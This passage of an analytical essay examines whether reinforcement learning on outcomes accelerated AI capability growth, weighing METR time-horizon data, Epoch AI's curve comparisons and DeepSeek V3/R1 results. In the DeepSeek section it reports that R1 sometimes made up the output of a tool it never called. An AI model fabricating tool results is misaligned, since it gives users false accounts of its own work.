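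Larger pretraining runs could also cause sudden gains. With Claude Mythos, Anthropic made about six months of progress in three months on its own version of the Epoch index, and then progress seemed to return to its earlier pace. Wiblin attributes the jump to Mythos being a new and much larger base model, perhaps five times the size of its predecessor. But Anthropic trained Mythos further before releasing it, so its results don't show the effect of pretraining alone, and the index measures much more than coherence.

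Comparing the old and new models at the same small inference budget can underestimate the effect of training. DeepSeek's model wrote longer and longer answers as its reinforcement learning went on. If outcome training teaches a model to use extra reasoning well, then the extra inference compute is part of how the training works. A more informative test would also give both models a large budget and check whether the old one could benefit from it.

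### One smooth trend

In August 2025, Greenblatt argued for a smooth trend, starting from the failed prediction of an 8-hour horizon by that month. The prediction had seemed plausible because developers had begun to spend far more on reinforcement learning, and software tasks are easy to check. Developers might have produced a very large jump within months by moving existing resources to long programming tasks.

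OpenAI reported using ten times as much computing power for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1, and several developers completed training runs much larger than GPT-4's. Yet GPT-5's time horizon was only a little over two hours, and a one-time jump when o3 came out could account for that year's faster progress. Greenblatt concluded that further increases in reinforcement learning would probably also bring steady progress. He lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%.

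This is good evidence against a very large jump, which would have been easy to see, but much weaker evidence against a moderate one. Going from two hours to eight is only two doublings, and a real jump of one doubling could easily be hidden by the uncertainty in METR's estimates.

Some people replied that developers had scaled up computing power but not the quality of the tasks their models practised on, and that the big jump would come once the tasks were good. Greenblatt answered in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) that better tasks had probably already driven much of the recent progress. A steady trend consists of many hard-won advances, each of which seems to the people working on it as if it should beat the trend, and progress would slow down without them. He counts perhaps two advances in about 20 years that massively broke the trend, namely deep learning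 at scale and possibly the pretraining of language models. He thinks reinforcement learning probably made progress in 2025 somewhat faster than the trend.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to see even more continuity. When asked on the Dwarkesh Podcast what scaling up reinforcement learning was supposed to teach a model, he said he had held the same hypothesis since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis".

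A smooth trend can still feel sudden to users. Wiblin attributes the excitement of late 2025 to the chance of an error at each step finally falling low enough that delegating a task became faster than doing it. Suppose a job takes a programmer an hour, and instructing an agent and checking its work takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the programmer still has to do the job. Delegating then saves time on average only if the agent succeeds more than half the time, so an improvement from 45% to 55% would make the agent worth using.

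A problem with the smooth-trend view is that almost any new method can count as the advance that kept the trend going. The view also doesn't explain what caused the progress. Gains from pretraining may have been fading just as reinforcement learning took off, and the two together may have produced a straight line. If so, reinforcement learning gave agents something that larger pretraining alone would not have, without a visible break in the trend.

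Greenblatt has since moved towards expecting faster progress. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) explains that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models of late 2025 beat his expectations, and that newer models did so again. He put the probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, about twice his earlier figure. For programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, he thought that agents could complete about half of those that would take a person between a month and several years. He had expected horizons on this type of task to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, and now estimated about 20 times.

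Greenblatt's explanation resembles the argument that agents can complete longer tasks if they can repair their errors. An agent can write its own tests and keep improving its work until they pass, so a bad decision seldom ruins the task. Greenblatt now thinks better of reinforcement learning, but he gives some of the credit to scaffolds. In May 2025 he thought scaffolds had done very little for general programming work. By 2026 he considered them important for tasks big enough to fill at least a third of what a model can read at once.

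### A boost that runs out

Reinforcement learning could also have caused a real but temporary acceleration, as Karpathy's remark about an overhang implies. How long the acceleration lasts depends on how quickly this training comes to use most of a developer's computing power.

Suppose a developer's training budget grows 3.5-fold a year, which is Greenblatt's guess for the industry, while its reinforcement learning, which starts at 1% of that budget, grows tenfold.

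| Year | Total training compute | Reinforcement learning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 1 | 350 | 10 | 3% |
| 2 | 1,225 | 100 | 8% |
| 3 | 4,288 | 1,000 | 23% |
| 4 | 15,006 | 10,000 | 67% |

A fifth year of tenfold growth would require 100,000 units, but the budget is about 52,500. So the developer has to slow down, even if reinforcement learning still works as well as before.

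Greenblatt guessed in May 2025 that o3's reinforcement learning had used about as much computing power as GPT-4's pretraining, and that developers had room for about 30 times more. If each generation of models uses ten times more than the last, that is only about one and a half generations. He later wrote that he had expected progress to be slower in 2026 than in 2025, partly because developers had already picked the "low-hanging fruit in RL". By spring 2026 he thought this mattered less than other factors, including a large increase in computing power, most of which he expected to go into pretraining.

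A temporary boost looks like a change of slope while it lasts and like a jump in level afterwards. If the doubling time falls from 7 months to 3.5 months for two years, the horizon grows about 116-fold in that time instead of 11-fold. Growth then returns to its old rate, but the models stay two years ahead of where they would have been. The slowdown would give people more time to prepare for the next models, but existing models would keep the abilities they had already gained.

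### Observations that would tell the views apart

The date of the break is also a weak test of the rival views. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the break in April 2024 on its own index and in October 2024 on METR's horizons, and o1 was released between those dates. The elicitation view predicts the same date as the view that training created a new ability, so only comparisons between models with the same base can distinguish these views.

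Tasks that software can't check are an imperfect test of whether outcome training caused the gains. Greenblatt points out that easy checking helps developers train a model and also helps the finished agent correct itself as it works. An agent could therefore do worse on uncheckable tasks even if outcome training had nothing to do with its success on checkable ones.

| Observation | Outcome training caused a step | Elicitation | Other causes | One smooth trend | Temporary boost |
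|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the break | When developers scaled up the training | When developers scaled up the training | When scaffolds, spending or data changed, perhaps on several dates | No clear break | A break at the scale-up, then a slowdown as the training takes a large share of compute |
| Models with the same base | Large gains on long tasks, even if the base model gets many attempts | Large gains on single attempts, but the base model catches up with many | Small gains if nothing else changes | Gains no larger than the trend needs | Large gains while developers can keep multiplying the training |
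| Change of scaffold | Most of the gain survives in a plain scaffold | Most of the gain survives | Older models improve a lot in new scaffolds, if scaffolds are the cause | No firm prediction | Most of the gain survives |
| Fixed spending per task | Much of the gain remains | Much of the gain remains, but shrinks if both models get many attempts | Most of the gain disappears, if spending is the cause | No firm prediction | Much of the gain remains |
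| Uncheckable tasks | Smaller gains, unless the new habits carry over | Gains wherever the base model has the ability and the habits carry over | Similar gains if spending is the cause, smaller ones if programming data is | Steady growth, possibly at another rate | Little boost, and so little slowdown later |

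## What the time-horizon data show

Time horizons have grown faster since 2024, and measurement error probably doesn't explain the difference. The shape and date of the change are much less certain. METR's estimates fit a jump when OpenAI released o1, followed by steeper growth, but they also fit steeper growth that began some months before or after the release.

### METR's estimates since GPT-4

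METR estimates the 50% time horizon at 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019), 36 seconds for GPT-3.5 (March 2022) and about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023). The table compares the horizons of some later models with the old trend, which starts at GPT-4's 4 minutes and doubles every 7 months.

| Model | Released | Measured horizon | Old trend from GPT-4 | Measured / old trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes | 1 |
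| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 4 minutes | 13 minutes | 0.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes | 32 minutes | 1.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 48 minutes | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 1 hour 11 minutes | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes | 1 hour 35 minutes | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 2 hours 8 minutes | 5.6 |

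The figures for o3 and GPT-5 are METR's, which tdo (2025) relayed in *tdko's Shortform* when GPT-5 came out. The figure for Opus 4.5 comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the measure's authors. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. Her *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

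On these numbers, horizons did not grow in the year after GPT-4. They returned roughly to the old trend with the full version of o1 and rose above it during 2025. With the usual uncertainty of a factor of two in each direction, the results for o1, o3 and GPT-5 are compatible with no change in the trend. The result for Opus 4.6 is hard to reconcile with the old trend, because the bottom of its interval is 2.5 times what that trend predicts. Even if GPT-4's true horizon was 8 minutes, the old trend would have reached only about 4.3 hours by the time Opus 4.6 was released.

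The table mixes two versions of METR's task set, because METR moved to a larger one in January 2026. GPT-4's figure comes from the new set, while those for o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 come from the old one. The move changed some estimates a great deal. The estimate for the late-2023 version of GPT-4, for example, fell from 9 minutes to 4.

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that horizons had doubled about every 7 months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. They added that the doubling time might have shortened to 3 to 5 months in 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, notes that this suggestion rested on only six models but argues that the larger task set confirmed it. METR's chart at the time showed a doubling about every 4 months for models released after 2023. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the doubling time is roughly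 3.6 months in the update that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November 2026.

The last two figures are closer together than the first two. A doubling every 4 months is eightfold growth a year, and a doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold. The LessWrong post had already put growth since 2024 at about tenfold a year, and predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computing power. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet, so any temporary boost from reinforcement learning has lasted at least until late 2026.

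Errors in the human task times affect individual horizons more than doubling times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long each task takes a person. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same number shifts the whole line on METR's chart up or down without changing its slope.

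An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that the people METR timed on longer tasks were more skilled. If people did the 4-minute tasks at a typical professional's speed but the 8-hour tasks at twice that speed, a typical professional would need 16 hours for the longer tasks. The rise from 4 minutes to 8 hours, which looks like about seven doublings, would then be about eight. This bias would cause METR to underestimate growth.

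### Where the estimates become unreliable

METR estimates the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time, which requires tasks that the agent often fails. By early 2026 it was running out of such tasks. The tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Even the larger set had only 19 software tasks longer than that, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least some of the time. Once an agent solves most of the longest tasks, its success rate falls to half somewhere beyond the data, and the estimate depends on how steeply the fitted curve drops. That is why the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is so high. METR first estimated 14.5 hours for the model, then about 12 after correcting a mistake in its calculations.

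METR gave its warning about measurements above 16 hours when it added an early version of Claude Mythos to its chart. METR runs each agent six times on each task, but *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that all runs of an agent on the same task had the same outcome in 83% of cases. If the runs were independent, this would happen in about 60% of cases. Six runs on one long task therefore provide little more information than one or two would, and adding runs can't make up for a shortage of tasks.

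The 80% time horizon avoids some of this difficulty, because an agent reaches 80% success on much shorter tasks. METR put GPT-4's 80% horizon at 37 seconds and, in its February estimates, Opus 4.6's at 1 hour 3 minutes. If the 80% horizon had doubled every 7 months, it would have reached only about 20 minutes. Growth was therefore faster than a 7-month doubling even at task lengths well within the range where METR has plenty of tasks, though the Opus 4.6 estimate is only about three times the 7-month projection at 80%, compared with more than five times at 50%.

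Cotra's forecasts give a further check, because Cotra made them before seeing the results. In January 2026, when Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours, the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra guessed 24 hours, with a one in five chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 achieved a large part of the increase Cotra had forecast for the year. By November, according to Faisal, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Cotra knew the data well and had allowed for some acceleration, but still underestimated the increase.

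METR's November update, the source of the newest figures, added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, because timing people on tasks that last weeks is expensive. Going from 12 hours to a 40-hour week is only 1.7 doublings, so if METR's estimates for the longest tasks are twice as long as they should be, that error accounts for more than half of the growth. The update also covers mostly work that software can check, and METR found that models were weaker at work that requires judgment.

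### Whether o1 looks like a jump

If outcome training caused a jump in level, o1 should stand well above the trend of the models before it. Whether it stands that far above depends on which earlier model the trend starts from.

A horizon that starts at h₀ and doubles every 7 months reaches

h₀ × 2^(m/7)

after m months. From GPT-4, released in March 2023, to the full version of o1 is 21 months, or exactly three doublings, so 4 minutes becomes 32. METR measured o1 at about 40, which is a third of a doubling more and well within the error. On METR's older task set, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5 minutes, and the projection is 40 minutes exactly.

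GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 9 minutes on the older task set. The same trend gives 18 minutes seven months later, and o1's horizon is more than twice that. Starting from Claude 3 Opus, which had a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2024, the trend gives about 10 minutes, and o1's horizon is four times that.

| Starting model | Starting horizon | Months to o1 | Projection | o1 / projection |
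|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 21 | 32 minutes | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 9 minutes | 7 | 18 minutes | 2.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 minutes | 9 | 10 minutes | 4 |

There are reasons to compare o1 with either GPT-4o or GPT-4. GPT-4o was OpenAI's main model just before o1, so starting from it comes closer to measuring what the new training added. But OpenAI built GPT-4o to be fast and cheap, and a larger model from the same months might have had a longer horizon. GPT-4 was the most capable model OpenAI could release at the time, but it was itself above the trend.

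GPT-3.5 had a horizon of 36 seconds in March 2022. A year of growth on the 7-month trend would have brought it to about 2 minutes, but GPT-4 reached 5 minutes on the same task set. GPT-4 therefore exceeded the projection by a factor of about 2.5, slightly more than o1 exceeded the projection from GPT-4o. As far as outsiders can tell, most of GPT-4's gain came from a larger pretraining run, so a jump as large as o1's doesn't by itself indicate a new kind of training. The difference is that o1's successors kept up the pace, raising horizons from 40 minutes to about 12 hours in 14 months, whereas horizons stalled for about a year after GPT-4.

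That is a doubling every 3.4 months. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was at the bottom of its interval, the doubling time would be 4.7 months, still much shorter than 7. For the doubling time to be 7 months, o1's horizon would also have to be 80 minutes, twice METR's estimate. Both errors together are possible but much less likely than either alone, so the change of slope is better supported than the jump.

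### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

A line drawn between two models depends too much on which two are chosen. In April 2026, the research group Epoch AI used the whole series to test which kind of curve best predicted models left out of the fit.

It used four measures of progress. The first was the logarithm of METR's time horizon on the newer task set, which turns steady doubling into a straight line. The second was its own Epoch Capabilities Index. The third was built from mathematics tests, ranging from competition problems to research-level questions. The fourth was based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems that a model solves by writing code.

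To put models that took different mathematics tests on one scale, Epoch AI used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model i an ability θ, and each question j a difficulty b and a sharpness a, and predicts that the model answers correctly with probability

σ(a_j(θ_i − b_j))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and equals 1/2 at zero. A model therefore has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability. The sharpness sets how quickly that chance rises with ability.

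Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line. The second used separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models, which allowed both a jump and a change of slope. The third was a line that could bend once, at whatever date fitted best. The other five accelerated smoothly, ranging from a line with a slight upward curve to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

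A more flexible curve almost always fits past data better, so a good fit is weak evidence that a curve will predict well. Epoch AI therefore compared curves using expanding-window validation. For the time horizon, it first fitted each curve to models released up to January 2024 and measured how far the curve's predictions were from the actual time horizons of models released in the next six months. It then added the next model to the fit and predicted again, repeating this to the end of the series. The best curve was the one with the smallest average error. Epoch AI had chosen six months as its main window in advance because it was long enough to be a real forecast but short enough for the limited data.

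Epoch AI repeated the exercise with several versions of the data. Some included only models that set a record on release, and others included every mainline release from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two more tracked the best available score day by day, because companies now release models more often, which alone can look like faster progress. Epoch AI also dropped observations, one at a time or in blocks, to see whether the ranking of the curves changed. The main conclusions held throughout, though Epoch AI calls this an approximate check, not a formal statistical test.

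Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted best for the time horizon, the capabilities index and the mathematics index. On these three measures, reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance, and their line was also two to three times as steep. If the older doubling time was 7 months, the new one would be 2.3 to 3.5 months.

This is the strongest statistical evidence for a break, and it fits the view that the new training caused one. But several smoothly accelerating curves, which have no break, also did well on each measure, so progress that had been gradually speeding up since 2023 would look much the same. Epoch AI also gave the two-line fit information that the other curves lacked, namely which models were reasoning models. A curve based on time alone predicts the same score for two models released in the same month, even if only one of them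 reasons at length. The two lines might therefore predict better simply because reasoning models score higher, whether or not the pace of progress changed. And because o1 wasn't released until September 2024, the earliest windows contained no reasoning models from which to estimate the second line.

WeirdML, which allows only five submissions and no outside tools, was the exception. A single straight line predicted its results best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained models for these conditions. The result also fits the idea that outcome training mainly taught models to repair their own mistakes, because five submissions leave little room for repair. It fits equally well with the idea that the gains came from spending more on each task, which WeirdML also limits. The first window for WeirdML already ran to January 2025, after o1's release, so the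 test was unlikely to detect a break in 2024.

Epoch AI cautions that the label "reasoning model" also covers more inference compute and written reasoning. The study is therefore evidence of a change that came with reasoning models, but it does not show which part of their design caused it.

### When the break came

The LessWrong reanalysis that put the break in April 2024, too early for o1 to have caused it, fitted two joined straight lines to METR's record-setting models and estimated the date of the bend from the data. It judged the fit by the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises every extra parameter. The bent line scored best, with the bend in February or March 2024.

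A commenter with long experience of such models warned that the date of a bend is usually unstable. The analyst tested this by thousands of times removing a random fifth of the AI models and refitting. The median date was late April 2024. Half of the dates fell between late February and early May, and 5% fell at or before the start of 2023. Only a few were later than mid-May, which was four months before OpenAI released the first version of o1.

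This is weaker evidence that the break came before o1 than it looks, because removing models only shows how much the date depends on which ones are in the data. It doesn't account for errors in the horizons themselves, which can easily be a factor of two. Some of the models around the break had horizons between 4 and 9 minutes, so an error of that size would be as large as the differences between them.

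Joined lines also can't represent a jump, and a real jump would make the bend look earlier than it was. Suppose horizons doubled every 7 months until September 2024, then jumped by J doublings and doubled every 3.5 months from there on. Counting months from the jump, the height of the old line in doublings is m/7 and that of the new one is J + m/3.5. The two lines meet where

m/7 = J + m/3.5

which gives m = −7J. If the jump was two-thirds of a doubling, or about 1.6-fold, the lines meet 4.7 months before it, in late April 2024. A method that looks for a bend could put it there even though nothing had changed in April.

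The analyst objected to any explanation of this kind. Several models that don't write out long reasoning, and that came out before or around the same time as o1, also lie on the faster line. If nothing had changed before September, they should lie on the slower line. The most important example is probably Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024 and which kept up well with o1 on software tasks.

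One commenter replied that reinforcement learning may already have improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in an earlier form that didn't teach models to reason at length before answering. The timing is possible, as DeepSeek published its GRPO method in 2024 and other developers may have had similar methods by then. But this is conjecture, because the main evidence for it is the same fact it is supposed to explain, that the model was unusually good at software engineering. Better-prepared programming data in pretraining would also explain that.

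In a later addition, the analyst fitted separate lines to models that write out their reasoning and models that don't, this time including models that had not set records. The two groups differed clearly enough that the analyst called the result good evidence that the reasoning models were responsible after all, but noted that developers may have greatly increased their reinforcement learning at the same time. This comparison supported a break with o1, although the analyst's earlier search for the date of the break, using the same measure, had supported one before o1.

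Other ways of dividing the data put much of the acceleration even later. In August 2025, Greenblatt estimated that horizons doubled about every 185 days in 2024, not much faster than the historical 210, and every 135 days in 2025. Epoch AI had earlier placed the break in METR's horizons in October 2024, shortly after OpenAI released the first version of o1. The estimated dates for the acceleration in this one series therefore range from February 2024 to some time in 2025. That period includes the release of o1, but also of several models without its kind of training, so the timing can't show whether that training caused the acceleration.

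### How much ability each doubling takes

On METR's chart, every doubling of the time horizon has the same height, whether from 4 minutes to 8 or from 4 hours to 8. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, asked whether every doubling also requires the same improvement in the AI. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

METR's method assumes that the difficulty of a task rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. If so, tasks of 4, 8 and 16 minutes are evenly spaced in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, which can be steep in one range and flat in another. They required only that longer tasks should never be easier on average, and used the same curve for all AI systems. With A for an AI's ability, t for the human time and f for the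 spline, the simpler of their two models is

log(p / (1 − p)) = A − β f(log₂ t)

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when the chance of success is 50%. The constant β sets how strongly difficulty reduces success. If f is a straight line, the formula becomes a version of METR's.

The curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for an AI than tasks that take 3. An AI therefore needs much less additional ability to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold rise.

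For example, suppose (with invented numbers) that the log-odds of success are 0.3 lower on 30-minute tasks than on 3-minute tasks, and a further 1.5 lower on 5-hour tasks. An AI that succeeds at half of 3-minute tasks would succeed at 43% of 30-minute tasks. A small gain in ability would raise that to 50%, increasing its time horizon tenfold, from 3 to 30 minutes. It would then succeed at only 18% of 5-hour tasks, and the next tenfold increase would require a gain five times as large.

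Most of the growth from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 falls within the flat stretch, where longer tasks are barely harder. Part of the apparent jump in 2024 may therefore come from the scale, since a modest improvement in this range would lengthen a model's horizon a lot. The flat stretch may also help explain why the starting point matters so much. Tasks of 4 and 9 minutes are about equally hard, so the data are weak evidence of which of the two is a model's horizon.

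To test their curves, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into five groups, keeping related tasks together, and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their models did better than METR's approach on all 12 scores they used. The improvement came largely from AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates for these systems fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves are almost the same.

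Another of their results is evidence that the scale did not cause the jump on METR's chart. They estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into minutes, and compared it with METR's published horizons. After rescaling, the two were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match. METR's straight line is a poor guide to which tasks a model with a 10-minute horizon can do, but because it uses results from tasks of every length, it still ranks and spaces the models almost exactly by ability. o1's lead over the earlier models in estimated ability is therefore nearly the same, proportionally, as its lead on METR's chart. The flat stretch mostly affects what the minutes mean, so anyone who concludes from the chart that o1 could do work ten times as long as GPT-4 could is probably overstating the change.

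The ability scale measures differences in log-odds on METR's tasks, and nobody has shown that equal differences in log-odds are equal improvements in capability. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps in the way that degrees Celsius do, so a small gain on a benchmark can be a large gain in capability, or the reverse. If Lewis is right, a claim that progress jumped or changed slope is always about a particular measure. Three measures agree in Epoch AI's study, which makes the break less likely to be a quirk of one scale, but all three draw heavily on the same kinds of programming and mathematics.

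Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the observed fact that horizons have grown exponentially overall, and their models don't use release dates. The flat stretch can't explain the fast growth since o1, because nearly all of that growth took place above 30 minutes, where each doubling takes more ability than before. But Nguyen and Fithian warn that longer tasks could contain new flat or steep stretches. METR's November update relies on these longer tasks, so a doubling time of 3.6 months may not reflect the same rate of improvement as a similar figure from 2025.

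### A possible second break

The pace of progress may have changed again in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually close access to the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI systems doing AI research.

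If this is right, the widening gap between METR's measurements and the old trend has at least two causes, and a single break in 2024 is too simple an account of it. Growth in horizons since late 2025 would then be poor evidence about outcome training, because it also includes whatever AI researchers contributed to every stage of development. The finding is hard for outsiders to assess. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

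The doubling time of METR's horizons changed less over the same period, falling from about 4 months to 3.6. The two results could both be true, since the assessment covers one company and uses a different index. The growth between late 2024 and late 2025 is probably the most useful part of the series for judging the effect of outcome training. Horizons doubled about every 4 months from o1 to Opus 4.5, on tasks that METR could still measure fairly well and before AI systems were doing much of the research.

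## Comparing models with and without the training

Models on a time-horizon chart differ in many ways at once. A better test compares versions of the same pretrained model that had different amounts of outcome training. Public comparisons of this kind suggest that the kind of task used in training matters a great deal. Training on single answers made DeepSeek's model only slightly better as an agent, while training on chained problems or agentic tasks produced much larger gains on longer tasks.

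### DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same pretrained model and released them less than a month apart. Only R1 had a large run of outcome-based reinforcement learning, and it reasons at length before it answers, while V3 mostly answers directly. In June 2025, METR published results for both models and a later version of each. It ran every model eight times on each of 131 longer tasks, with nearly the same scaffold.

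| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 18.5 minutes | 3.9 minutes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 26.9 minutes | 4.3 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | March 2025 | 23.1 minutes | 5.3 minutes |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 31.2 minutes | 3.8 minutes |

R1's 50% horizon was 1.46 times as long as V3's, which is a little over half a doubling, or about four months of progress on the old 7-month trend. The gap between the two later versions was slightly smaller. The intervals overlap a lot (9 to 35 minutes for V3 and 14 to 51 for R1), but the models attempted the same tasks, so the ratio is probably more certain than either figure. On an earlier task set, METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) put V3 at just under 33 minutes and R1 at just over 35.

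If outcome training mainly makes agents more reliable, the 80% horizon should have grown at least as much as the 50% horizon. But the 80% horizon grew by only 12% from V3 to R1, and it was shorter for the later version of R1 than for the later version of V3.

Even the small gain at 50% may come partly from longer output. METR allowed R1 up to 8 million tokens per run and V3 only 2 million, and R1's runs cost about four times as much. The difference in limits probably doesn't explain the gain, because METR's preliminary analysis suggested that a larger token budget would not have helped V3 much. But R1 still reasoned more before each action.

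The same training had much larger effects on tests that require a single program. METR notes that R1 beat V3 by 30 percentage points on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, but by only 7 on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of bugs in real software projects. METR's staff looked at R1's work as an agent and found that R1 was poor at recovering from its own mistakes. It would try and fail several times to debug its code when starting again might have worked better. It sometimes made up the output of a tool it had never called.

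This is evidence against the idea that learning to recheck its algebra also teaches a model to repair its work as an agent. But R1 had little practice with tools, and METR spent only about a day adapting the scaffold to each model for the June tests. METR speculated that even basic training for agentic work could improve R1 significantly. V3 is also an imperfect control, because DeepSeek had already fine-tuned it and given it some reinforcement learning.

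OpenAI's models show a larger difference. GPT-4o had a horizon of 9 minutes, and o1-preview, the early version of o1, had a horizon of 22 minutes. OpenAI hasn't said whether the two share a pretrained model, so some or all of the difference may come from a better pretrained model rather than the training.

### Counting the steps a model can carry out

METR's tasks require skill as well as coherence. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that requires almost no skill. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet by turn 15, Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller open models in this test, had made an error in more than half of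 its runs.

Larger models lasted much longer before failing, even though the smaller ones could already do each step. Scaling up pretraining can therefore improve at least this simple kind of coherence without any change in outcome training.

The models also made more errors as a run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns that a model sees, replacing some of its answers with wrong ones. When the record contained no errors, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the record contained, the more new mistakes the models made, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Making the model larger did not reduce the effect. We would expect self-conditioning from a model that has learned to continue text.

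Repairing errors is more valuable when an agent's mistakes make further mistakes more likely, an effect called self-conditioning. If every step has a 1% chance of error whatever came before, an agent loses nothing by leaving a harmless mistake in place. With self-conditioning, an agent's error rate keeps rising until it repairs its mistakes.

With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught the models to aim for success instead of continuing the text, or that the models may have worked out each turn afresh without looking back at their earlier answers. Removing old turns from the record also reduced the effect of earlier errors in models that weren't reasoning, which supports the second explanation.

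The Qwen3 result is weak evidence about training because the experiment compared the same trained model with reasoning on and off, not a trained model with an untrained one. Ignoring earlier answers is also easier in a sum than in most agentic work, where an agent that broke part of a program two hours ago, for example, still has to deal with the broken program.

The largest published difference between V3 and R1 comes from another version of this task, in which the model receives many words at once and gives the total. Sinha and colleagues measured the largest number of words at which each model was right at least 80% of the time. V3 could handle no more than six, while R1 handled over 100. But V3 had to answer immediately, and R1 could write out its working. Models without R1's training also managed many more steps when the researchers asked them to reason in writing first. Much of the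 gap therefore comes from longer output, which the training encourages but a simple instruction can also produce.

### GPT-4.5 and Grok 4

Developers have also released models that come close to isolating one kind of scaling. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), GPT-4.5 "scales pre-training further" than GPT-4o and had similar fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. It was OpenAI's largest model at the time but lacked o1's training in long reasoning.

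In preliminary tests, METR found that GPT-4.5 had a longer time horizon than GPT-4o but a shorter one than o1 or the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the task set that METR used a few months later, GPT-4o had a horizon of 9 minutes and that version of Claude had one of 29 minutes. If the models ranked in the same order on those tasks, GPT-4.5's horizon would be between 9 and 29 minutes.

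Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released three days before GPT-4.5, can reason at length and had a horizon of 54 minutes. GPT-4's horizon on the same tasks was 5.4 minutes. If that had doubled every 7 months, it would have reached about 55 minutes by late February 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was therefore almost exactly on the old trend, while GPT-4.5, which mainly had more pretraining, probably reached about half that trend value or less. This supports the view that new kinds of training kept the trend going after larger pretraining was no longer enough.

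The comparison doesn't show that long reasoning was necessary. The October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4.5, though neither model reasoned at length. Anthropic may have given Claude better data or more practice with programming tools. GPT-4.5 might also have done much better with agentic training.

By contrast, when xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it claimed to have used about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Outsiders have had no way to check this.

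| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 92 minutes |
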